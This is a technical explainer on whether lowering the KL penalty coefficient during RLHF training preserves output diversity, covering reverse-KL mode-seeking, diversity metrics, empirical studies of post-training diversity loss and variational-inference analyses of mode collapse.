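# Does annealing the KL coefficient preserve output diversity in RLHF?

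## What are the KL coefficient, annealing and output diversity?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Before RLHF, a model usually learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Models often give less varied outputs after RLHF than before it. For example, a model asked ten times for a story may write much the same story each time.

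A common explanation for the loss of output diversity is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that keeps the new model close to the old one. Training with this penalty amounts to fitting one probability distribution to another by reverse KL divergence, which has a reputation for settling on one part of a distribution and missing the rest. That reputation comes from variational inference, a statistical method that approximates a distribution too hard to sample from by fitting a simpler one to it. Variational inference also has a remedy called annealing, which fits a flattened version of the target first and then sharpens it step by step. The RLHF equivalent is to start training with a heavy KL penalty and gradually reduce it.

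### The RLHF objective

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the standard RLHF pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score predicting how much people would like the response. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its responses received higher scores.

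The model in training is the policy, π. It is a probability distribution over responses, and π(y) is the probability that it gives response y to some fixed prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning step. With r(y) for the reward, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

E_π means an average over responses sampled from the policy. The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the KL coefficient β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. To estimate the distance, one samples a response from the policy and subtracts its log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the policy. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted β times this difference from the reward of each sampled response in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application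 of the method to language models. They wanted the penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference will produce nonsense that scores well.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) stress in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is true even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

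Some current recipes omit the KL penalty, so with β at zero throughout, they have no coefficient to anneal. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning and that the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 have no reference policy.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and swapping the two can change its value. Let p be the target distribution and q the distribution fitted to it.

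- Reverse KL is KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y)], an average over samples from the fitted distribution. It is large when q puts mass where p has little.
- Forward KL is KL(p‖q) = E_p[log p(y) − log q(y)], an average over samples from the target. It is large when q has little mass somewhere that p has a lot.

Suppose the target p gives probability one half to each of two answers, and q gives probability one to the first. The reverse KL is log 2, about 0.69. The forward KL is infinite because q never produces the second answer, which makes up half of p's samples. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because its penalty for dropping half the target is modest and finite. A mode here is a separate region of high probability, which for a language model means a distinct kind of answer.

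Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, minimises a forward KL from the data to the model because its samples come from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy itself and, with the KL penalty, minimises a reverse KL.

### Why maximising reward with a KL penalty is a reverse-KL fit

The penalty in J is already a reverse KL, measured to the reference policy. The fit that matters is to a different distribution, which appears when one collects the terms of J. Writing out the penalty gives

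J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β·log π(y) + β·log π_ref(y)].

Taking −β outside the average turns this into

J(π) = −β·E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))].

The expression inside the second logarithm is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. It is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and define

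G_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Then log(π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) equals log G_β(y) + log Z, and substitution gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖G_β).

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising J means minimising KL(π‖G_β), the reverse KL divergence between the policy and the target distribution G_β. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. If the policy can represent any distribution, the unique maximiser of J is therefore G_β. Ziegler and colleagues stated the form of this optimum in 2019, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the full derivation.

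*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes β as a temperature, and the formula also shows why. When β is very large, r/β is close to zero for every response, so the exponential factor is close to one and G_β is nearly the reference policy. When β is very small, even small differences in reward become large differences in probability, and G_β concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. For example, a made-up prompt might have two possible answers: a common one with reference probability 90% and reward 1, and an unusual one with reference probability 10% and reward 2.

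| β | Common answer under G_β | Unusual answer under G_β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The target distribution is most diverse at an intermediate β. Lowering β first brings the probabilities of the two answers closer together and then pushes one of them toward zero, so a smaller coefficient does not always mean less diversity.

The target depends on β only through r/β, so values of β can't be compared across experiments without knowing the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's outputs, and still used different values of β for different tasks: 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts.

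### The objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret this mathematics as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r(y)/β) serves as the evidence, and G_β is the posterior, the original model updated to account for the reward.

Their derivation starts from an imaginary yes-or-no event, "the output is optimal", and sets its probability given response y to exp(r(y)). For this to be a probability the reward must never be positive, which one can arrange for any bounded reward by subtracting a constant. The overall probability of the event under the prior is then the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)), which is Z for β = 1. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of logarithms, gives

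log Z ≥ E_π[r(y)] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1, and using another value of β is equivalent to rescaling the reward. Statisticians call this expression an evidence lower bound, and variational inference raises it by adjusting π. The gap between the two sides equals KL(π‖G_β).

Most usefully, the Bayesian reading separates choosing the target distribution, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, from getting a network to match it, which they call inference. The language of reward maximisation obscures this distinction. A tuned model can lack variety because G_β itself has little, or because training failed to reach a varied G_β. A remedy for the second problem, such as annealing in variational inference, need not affect the first. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers limited guidance for choosing settings such as β.

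### What annealing means

Annealing the KL coefficient means lowering β during training from a high starting value. The target stays near the reference policy early on, and the reward shapes it more as β falls. A KL schedule is any rule that changes β during training, and some schedules are not annealing. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a desired distance from the reference policy and used a feedback controller that raised β when the policy was too far away and lowered it when the policy was too close, by at most 2% per update.

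Papers on variational inference often use β for the inverse temperature, which is written b here because β is the KL coefficient. Annealed variational inference replaces a target p with p^b, rescaled to sum to one, and raises b towards 1. A small b flattens the target and brings its modes closer together in probability. Lowering the KL coefficient raises 1/β, so both procedures move from a gentler target to a sharper one. However, b acts on the whole target, whereas 1/β multiplies only the reward and does not flatten the reference policy. At a high β, answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives therefore remain rare under the target.

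Sampling temperature is a separate control. A language model writes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Dividing the logits by a temperature T before sampling makes the choice of token more random when T is above 1 and more predictable when T is below 1. Users can change T after training without altering the model, whereas changing β alters what the model learns.

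An entropy bonus is also easy to confuse with a larger KL coefficient. Entropy, H(π) = −E_π[log π(y)], measures how spread out a distribution is. The KL penalty already contains it, since

−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + E_π[log π_ref(y)],

an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma. Lowering β therefore weakens the push towards spread and the pull towards the reference by the same proportion. A separate bonus η·H(π) breaks that link. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the target that results: it is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η))·exp(r(y)/(β+η)). The bonus softens the effect of the reward, as a larger β would, and it also flattens the reference. With η equal to β, two answers that the reference favours 9 to 1 enter the new target at 3 to 1 before the reward has any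 say. No value of β alone does this.

"KL annealing" is also an established term for variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a short code and reconstruct the data from it. The weight on their KL term usually starts near zero and rises. This is meant to prevent posterior collapse, in which the network fails to use the code. Annealing in RLHF runs in the opposite direction and addresses a different problem, so success in one setting is not evidence of success in the other.

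### Measures of diversity

Researchers measure diversity in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over token positions. It takes little compute to measure during training, but it measures uncertainty about wording and may not reflect the variety of ideas. Imagine a model that writes 200-token stories. Its first token picks one of ten plots with equal probability, and the rest of the text is fixed for each plot. Its entropy is log 10 for the first token and zero afterwards, an average of about 0.012. A second model always tells the same plot but chooses at random between two synonyms at every token. Its average entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, which is sixty times higher even though it has fewer plots. Training can therefore lower token entropy by removing choices between synonyms without reducing the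 variety of ideas, and it can also reduce the variety of ideas while token entropy stays high.

Counts of distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, have a similar weakness. The measure is the share of n-grams in a set of responses that are different from one another. Semantic measures are meant to compare meanings instead. They usually convert each response into a vector, called an embedding, and average the distances between the vectors. A trained network produces the embeddings, so the result depends on which texts the network maps to nearby vectors, and incoherent text may score as very diverse.

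In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) used computer programs instead of embeddings for part of their work. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks and ran every generated program on a set of test inputs. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something each time, and treated two programs as having the same meaning if their outputs agreed on every test. One of their scores is the number of valid programs with different behaviour divided by the number of programs sampled, which comes close to counting distinct good answers. In code generation, they found that reinforcement learning was associated with less variety in wording and syntax but no loss of semantic diversity, so real models can also lose variety in form without losing it in content.

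The paper also uses a score based on pairs of programs, which suits the question less well because it counts a pair as different when one program works and the other is broken. A model would score about 0.5 even if half its outputs were broken and the other half were copies of a single working program.

Diversity can also be measured per prompt, by comparing several responses to the same prompt, or across prompts, by comparing responses to different prompts. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question has no per-prompt diversity, though its answers to different questions may have little in common. Conversely, a model may produce many ideas for every prompt but put all of them in the same format and tone. The target G_β is a separate distribution for each prompt, so measuring per-prompt diversity directly tests whether training has lost modes.

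For mathematics and code, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) treats pass@k with k above 1 as a measure of diversity. If a model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, its pass@1 (accuracy on a single attempt) and pass@8 are both 50%. If another model has an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@8 is above 99%. In training with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, pass@k often falls while pass@1 rises, according to Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026). But pass@k is only indirect evidence of variety among good answers, because ten different correct proofs get the same score as ten copies of one proof.

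A fair test of annealing also has to compare runs at equal quality. A run that spends its early steps under a heavy penalty may end closer to the reference policy, with more variety and less reward, and a larger constant β would have had the same effect. Matching the coefficient does not solve this, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues plot reward against the diversity of valid answers for many checkpoints, which shows whether one method gives more diversity at equal reward or only a different balance between the two. The same comparison for annealing would test whether a schedule that lowers β leaves the model with more distinct good answers to the same prompt than a constant β that reaches the same reward.

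## How much diversity does RLHF remove, and does a constant KL penalty prevent it?

RLHF can remove most of the variety in a model's answers to a single prompt. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this reduction by training the same models in different ways to summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on posts with summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons, and then ran PPO with β = 0.05. They also tried best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

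For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and 16 from the RLHF model. They scored each set on distinct n-grams (adjusted for length), on the average distance between embeddings, and on how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. The RLHF model scored far lower on the first two measures and about the same on the third. The drop was larger in OPT, an older family of models that they trained at five sizes. In the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the n-gram score fell from 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.07 after RLHF, and the embedding score fell from 0.45 to 0.06.

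Most of this loss was within prompts. When diversity was measured across prompts, using one summary from each of many posts, the largest OPT model scored 0.87 on n-grams and 0.73 on embeddings both before and after RLHF. In LLaMA, RLHF slightly lowered both across-prompt scores but best-of-16 did not, so the reward model alone does not explain that small loss. Kirk and colleagues give no per-prompt scores for best-of-16, so it is unclear how much of the large within-prompt loss comes from the reward and how much from PPO.

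The result also covers only one kind of task. In initial tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

### Losses before reinforcement learning

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their figures exclude any diversity that fine-tuning removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured diversity after every stage of training in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released the intermediate models. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the RL-Zero models skipped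 the first two stages. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and aims at the same KL-regularised optimum as RLHF.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and averaged the distances between embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
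|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss in both Think and Instruct. The reinforcement learning stage, which had no KL penalty, changed average diversity very little, but some individual losses were large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the pretrained model's. RL-Zero's diversity figure of 93% is not a comparison at equal quality, because those models solved only 50–61% of the GSM8K problems, while Think solved 93%.

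Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 57–64% of the drop in diversity remained on maths problems and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, studied supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. They pretrained models of three sizes, fine-tuned them on a public set of instructions and answers, and asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labeled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes. Fine-tuning lowered the average entropy of the labels from 8.24 to 6.86 in the smallest model, from 8.47 to 6.64 in the middle one and from 8.56 to 6.88 in the largest.

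The fine-tuning data seem to be responsible. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on about 200,000 short stories each, spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Copies trained on more topics wrote about a wider range of topics. Models that fitted their fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories. Olmo 3 is consistent with the first finding. The reasoning examples for Think came from only two other models, while the examples for Instruct came from more sources. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think model and still recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

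Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, yet it still reduces diversity when its target is narrow. Reverse KL, the usual explanation of mode collapse, can't explain this part of the diversity loss, and changing the KL coefficient in a later stage doesn't address its cause.

Supervised fine-tuning limits what the KL penalty can preserve, because the fine-tuned model is normally the reference policy. Suppose a pretrained model sets 10% of its stories at sea, and fine-tuning cuts that to 0.1%. A very large β then holds the share near 0.1%. Lowering β raises the share only if the reward favours sea stories, since answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions in the target distribution. A schedule that starts with a large β therefore initially keeps the policy close to the narrowed distribution.

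### Constant penalties with a learned reward

Kirk and colleagues trained a summarising model with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger coefficients gave less per-prompt diversity and generally worse summaries, even though the model had diversity to preserve and a larger β should have preserved more of it.

This result is strange, and they do not explain it. A policy that matched its target at a large enough β would have nearly all the diversity of the fine-tuned model. Training at high β most likely did not reach its target, unless the rewards were spread so widely that even a β of 1.0 was small.

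In other experiments, a larger β did increase diversity. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made outputs more diverse and lowered the reward model's scores. *SuperHF* (2023) tested a wider range of β, using repeated supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model reached the highest rewards with β at zero, but its completions were very similar to one another. Raising β to 0.35 made them about as varied as those of the original LLaMA model, with slightly lower rewards. The difference from Kirk and colleagues' results may come from the training algorithm, though the tasks and models differ too.

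Both of these experiments found more diversity at less reward, so neither shows a gain at equal reward.

### Constant penalties with a verifiable reward

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves what a constant KL penalty does in a simplified planning task, finding a path through a network of points. The language model receives a start and a destination, writes the path one point at a time, and earns a reward of 1 if every step is valid. The proofs assume that the model chooses each point based only on the current point and the destination.

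Without a KL penalty, diversity keeps falling even after the model has stopped making mistakes. Every path then earns the same reward, so the updates cancel out on average, but each update still raises the probability of whichever step the model sampled. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over valid steps to the model's own distribution never shrinks on average.

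The proof covers a basic policy gradient algorithm. GRPO, a variant of PPO that is now common for reasoning models, compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. If all the responses are correct, GRPO makes no reward-driven update, so this particular drift would stop.

With a penalty, training can settle only where each possible next step has one of two probabilities. The first is proportional to

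π_ref(step)·exp(v/β),

where v is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. This keeps some of the reference policy's variety. The second is zero, because a model never samples a step with zero probability and so gets no signal to bring it back. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the penalty saves every valid path.

Wang and colleagues checked the theory with a one-layer transformer on a network of 100 points. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training problems but eventually gave only one path for each problem across 100 samples. Larger penalties preserved more distinct correct paths but lowered training accuracy.

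A 7-billion-parameter model showed much the same trade-off in Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues' *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025). They used GRPO, with β at 0 or 0.1, to train it to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Without the penalty, the model was more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems given 256 attempts. With β at 0.1, accuracy improved less, but coverage stayed close to that of the starting model. On one problem they examined closely, the model trained without a penalty produced 16 identical proofs.

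Two experiments with much smaller coefficients conflict with this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), adding a penalty with β = 0.001 to GRPO left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. In Xu, Yao and colleagues' *AGPO* (2026), pass@256 barely moved when β was 0, 0.0005 or 0.001. AGPO is a modified form of GRPO that works mainly by making wrong answers less likely, and it reinforces correct answers less when they are already common. It may already preserve the variety that a KL penalty would, so the result may not carry over to ordinary GRPO.

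### Why the results conflict

The simplest difference is the size of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 10. The penalty is then 1 when β is 0.1, enough to cancel the reward, but only 0.01 when β is 0.001. The AGPO experiment therefore compared no penalty with almost none, so its flat result is little evidence about coefficients like the one used for Lean proofs. The small penalty also makes the fall in pass@128 harder to explain, since a penalty too weak to preserve diversity should also be too weak to reduce it. That fall comes from a comparison at a single coefficient and might be due to random variation between training runs.

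The starting model also matters. Wang and colleagues argue that a penalty keeps valid but uncommon answers from disappearing when the reference policy is already capable, but stops good answers from becoming common when the reference is weak. This fits the Lean experiment, whose starting model could already solve many of the problems given enough attempts. It doesn't fit Kirk and colleagues' sweep, where a larger penalty reduced diversity even though the reference model's outputs were varied.

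Some of the disagreement may come from how long each study trains. In *APO* (2025), which trained models to reason about images and text, the run without a penalty was ahead for most of training but later declined, while the penalised run kept improving. Diversity can also fall steadily as training continues. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a run without a penalty raised pass@1 on its training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. A comparison early in training could therefore miss most of the benefit of a penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, keeps the penalty because it sustained entropy better than the alternatives tried, although the researchers had to reset the reference policy during training.

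Controlling a policy's KL from the reference doesn't control how diverse its output is. *ReCo* (2026) modifies GRPO to make its output less concentrated. At the end of training, its entropy was 0.1636, compared with 0.0409 for ordinary GRPO, although the two policies' KL values were on a similar scale. Two policies can have the same KL from the reference if the one with more entropy also gives more responses that are unlikely under the reference.

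Entropy also doesn't determine how many problems a model can solve. In the study that found the fall in pass@128, the researchers raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, but its pass@k was still lower.

Some papers use "collapse" to mean a failure of training, which is not necessarily a loss of diversity. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that removing the KL penalty easily led to "training collapse", and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented it. *UpSkill* (2026) also found that a penalty, with β = 1, stabilised training that often broke down without one. A tiny coefficient could plausibly prevent such a breakdown, because the penalty becomes noticeable when the policy moves very far from the reference, even if β is small. The same coefficient may not protect uncommon answers in a run that is going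 well.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models since 2025 have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes the influential argument that the penalty is unnecessary because a model has to move far from the original to learn to write long chains of reasoning.

Verifiable rewards also weaken an older reason for the penalty, which is that learned reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar text. A program that checks the final answer to a maths problem works just as well when the reasoning is unfamiliar. Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero by default for this kind of reward. Computing the penalty also requires the reference model to score every response, and *iGRPO* (2026) sets β to zero to reduce this overhead.

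The DAPO team still saw entropy fall quickly in early runs, with nearly identical responses to some prompts. They changed PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Under the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. They raised the upper limit to 28%, which gave unlikely tokens more room to grow and kept entropy higher. DAPO scored 50% on a mathematics competition where their basic GRPO run scored 30%, but they did not test removing the KL penalty separately, so the improvement is not evidence for or against removing it.

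When β is zero and all correct answers earn the same reward, the objective neither rewards nor penalizes variety among them. How much variety remains depends on the starting model and the path training takes.

Annealing in such a run would require adding a penalty and then lowering it to zero. Comparing this only with the original run would combine the effect of having a penalty with the effect of reducing it over time. Testing the schedule itself requires a third run with a constant penalty.

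## When does fitting with reverse KL lose modes?

Papers on language models, such as the one by Li and colleagues, often describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", a term that covers two failures. Sometimes the fitted model is too simple to represent the target, so even the best fit leaves modes out, and sometimes the model could represent the whole target, but training produces a model that covers only part of it. Annealing changes the path that training takes, so it might prevent the second failure, but it can't prevent the first.

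### The cost of leaving out a mode

Reverse KL is an average over samples from the fitted distribution q, so a region where q has no probability adds nothing to it, however much of the target p lies there. Leaving the region out still carries an indirect penalty, because the probabilities in q must sum to one and the missing mass has to go elsewhere.

Suppose q has the same shape as the target p on a region that holds a share s of the target's mass, and is zero everywhere else. Inside that region q equals p/s, so log(q/p) = −log s for every sample, and the reverse KL is −log s. When s is 1/2, this is log 2, as in the earlier two-answer example. The reverse KL is only 0.11 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) when q leaves out a tenth of the target's mass, and 0.01 when it leaves out a hundredth, so dropping a rare kind of answer barely increases it.

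Placing mass where p is low can increase the reverse KL far more. If 10% of q's samples fall where q is a million times higher than p, those samples alone add 0.1 × log(1,000,000), or 1.38 nats. If p is zero there, the reverse KL is infinite. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls divergences with this property "zero-forcing" because a zero in the target forces a zero in the fit.

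### One Gaussian fitted to two

The table compares two ways to fit a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3. One fit sits on a single peak, and the other is broad and spans both.

| Fitted Gaussian | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The Gaussian at +3 has almost the same shape as the right half of the target but is twice as high, so nearly every sample contributes log 2 to the reverse KL. The broad Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the target, which makes it the best Gaussian under forward KL. But a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and +1, where the target has only 2.3% of its mass, and its density at zero is 28 times the target's. Reverse KL is therefore lower for the Gaussian on one peak. A Gaussian at −3 has the same reverse KL as the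 one at +3, so which peak the fit keeps depends on the starting point.

The broad fit keeps both modes, but it can put most of its mass on values that are very improbable under the target, as it does in a two-peaked example in course notes from the University of Edinburgh. The equivalent for a language model would be producing text halfway between two good answers, which is probably not a good answer.

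The distance between the modes also matters, because even a single Gaussian drops one only when the peaks are far enough apart. Among Gaussians centred at zero, the lowest reverse KL is 0.84, at a variance of about 7.5. This is still higher than the 0.69 for a Gaussian on one peak. If the peaks move in to −2 and +2, the best centred Gaussian has a reverse KL of only 0.23, compared with 0.63 for a Gaussian on one peak, so minimising reverse KL favours covering both.

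### Families that can't represent the target

The family is the set of distributions that the fitted model can represent. A Gaussian has only one peak, so if the family contains only Gaussians, even the best fit to a target with two separated peaks will be inexact.

Which mode the fit keeps depends on each mode's total mass. Minka fitted a Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow peak and a short, wide one, using a range of divergences, including both directions of KL. With the most strongly zero-forcing divergences, the Gaussian fitted the mode with more mass, even though the other mode was taller.

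Another of Minka's examples is closer to text. Two variables, x and y, are always equal: both are 0 with probability 1/4, and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The fitted model chooses x and y independently. If it sometimes chooses x = 0 and sometimes x = 1, it will also produce unequal pairs, which have zero probability under the target, and the reverse KL will be infinite. Only two fits avoid this. Always choosing 1 for both gives a reverse KL of log(4/3), or 0.29, and always choosing 0 gives log 4, or 1.39. Both are local minima, so training that starts near the worse one can stay there. Minimizing forward KL gives each variable its correct probabilities, but three eighths of the pairs are then unequal.

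A model that chose the two words of a city's name independently would have the same problem, because it could not produce both "New York" and "Los Angeles" without also producing mixtures such as "New Angeles". A model that chooses the second word based on the first can produce both names and no mixtures, so its best fit under reverse KL includes both.

GX-Chen and colleagues, citing Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), write that the usual intuition about reverse KL, that it is mode-seeking, applies when the family of distributions is not expressive enough to bring the divergence to zero. Illustrations of mode-seeking often use such a restricted family. For example, the figure in LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning* shows the best fit among Gaussians.

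GX-Chen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian and a categorical distribution under both reverse and forward KL. The Gaussian covered one peak under reverse KL and spread out under forward KL. The categorical distribution, which has a separate adjustable probability for each possible value, recovered all the peaks in both cases.

A short calculation explains the categorical result. Let q_i = exp(θ_i)/Σ_j exp(θ_j), which is how a language model turns logits into token probabilities. The gradient of the reverse KL is then

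∂KL(q‖p)/∂θ_i = q_i·[log(q_i/p_i) − KL(q‖p)].

Gradient descent stops only when this gradient is zero for every i. If every q_i is positive, the ratio q_i/p_i must then be the same for every i, and since both distributions sum to one, q must equal p. So training can't settle on one mode while the other still has some probability. But recovering the other mode can take a very long time, because the factor q_i makes the update tiny when q_i is tiny.

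### Training that misses the best fit

Reverse KL is convex in q, so if training could adjust q freely among all distributions, gradient descent would lead to the target. But training adjusts the parameters of a mixture or a network, and reverse KL need not be convex in those parameters. Training can therefore stop at a poor fit even when some parameters would match the target exactly.

Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, analysed a case simple enough to solve. The target was a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians in d dimensions, centred at a distance R on either side of the origin. The fitted distribution was also a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, so it could match the target exactly.

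The fitted weights were first fixed at the target's values and the centres at the correct distance from the origin, so training only had to find the right directions. Below a critical distance R_c, the only stable end points had one component on each mode. Above R_c, there was also a stable end point with both components on the same side, and the random starting directions determined which end point training reached.

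The target's modes attract each component of q, while the entropy of q pushes the two components apart. This repulsion shrinks exponentially with R², so the components move almost independently when the modes are far apart. If both start on the same mode's side, both move to that mode.

Unequal weights in the target make this more likely. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, give a formula for the dividing line when R is large and there is no annealing. Let w be the heavier mode's share of the target, and let c be the cosine of the angle between a component's starting direction and that mode. The component goes to the lighter mode only if c is below −ε, where

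ε = log(w/(1 − w)) / (2R²).

With equal weights, ε is zero and the components end on different modes about half the time. With w = 0.8 and R = 3, ε is 0.077. This small bias matters in high dimensions because random directions there are nearly perpendicular, so c is usually close to zero. In 512 dimensions, c has a standard deviation of 0.044, and the formula implies that each component has about a 4% chance of going to the lighter mode and the two separate in about 8% of runs. In 10 dimensions, they would separate in about 48%. Soletskyi and colleagues suggest restarting with another random seed when the dimension is moderate. With weights this unequal, restarting would rarely work in thousands of dimensions.

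When Soletskyi and colleagues also let the fitted weights change, collapse took a different form. Both components first moved towards the same mode. Once one reached it, the other's weight shrank, and because the updates to a component's centre are proportional to its weight, that component nearly stopped moving. When R was below the critical distance, the stalled component eventually recovered, but they estimate that the delay grows like exp(R²). By that estimate, increasing R from 2 to 3 makes the delay about 150 times longer. A run can therefore look collapsed only because it hasn't lasted long enough.

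Soletskyi and colleagues found a similar pattern in normalizing flows, neural networks that transform random noise into samples and can calculate each sample's probability. In two dimensions, a flow recovered both modes at R = 2.5 but lost one at R = 3.1. They conclude that the optimisation procedure causes this kind of collapse and that a more expressive family of distributions does not prevent it.

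*Mode Collapse Emerges from Low-Rank Biases in the Learning Dynamics* also attributes mode collapse to optimisation, which it reports pushes networks towards simple, low-rank solutions. It finds this bias in both variational inference and flow matching, a method that learns from samples of the target and doesn't minimise a reverse KL. So a trained model may lose modes for reasons largely unrelated to the direction of the divergence.

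Fitting with reverse KL can lose a mode even when it starts from a broad distribution. Fogliani and colleagues tried this in 512 dimensions, with R = 3 and a target split 80/20 between its modes. The fitted Gaussians started wide enough to cover both modes but quickly narrowed and ended on the same one.

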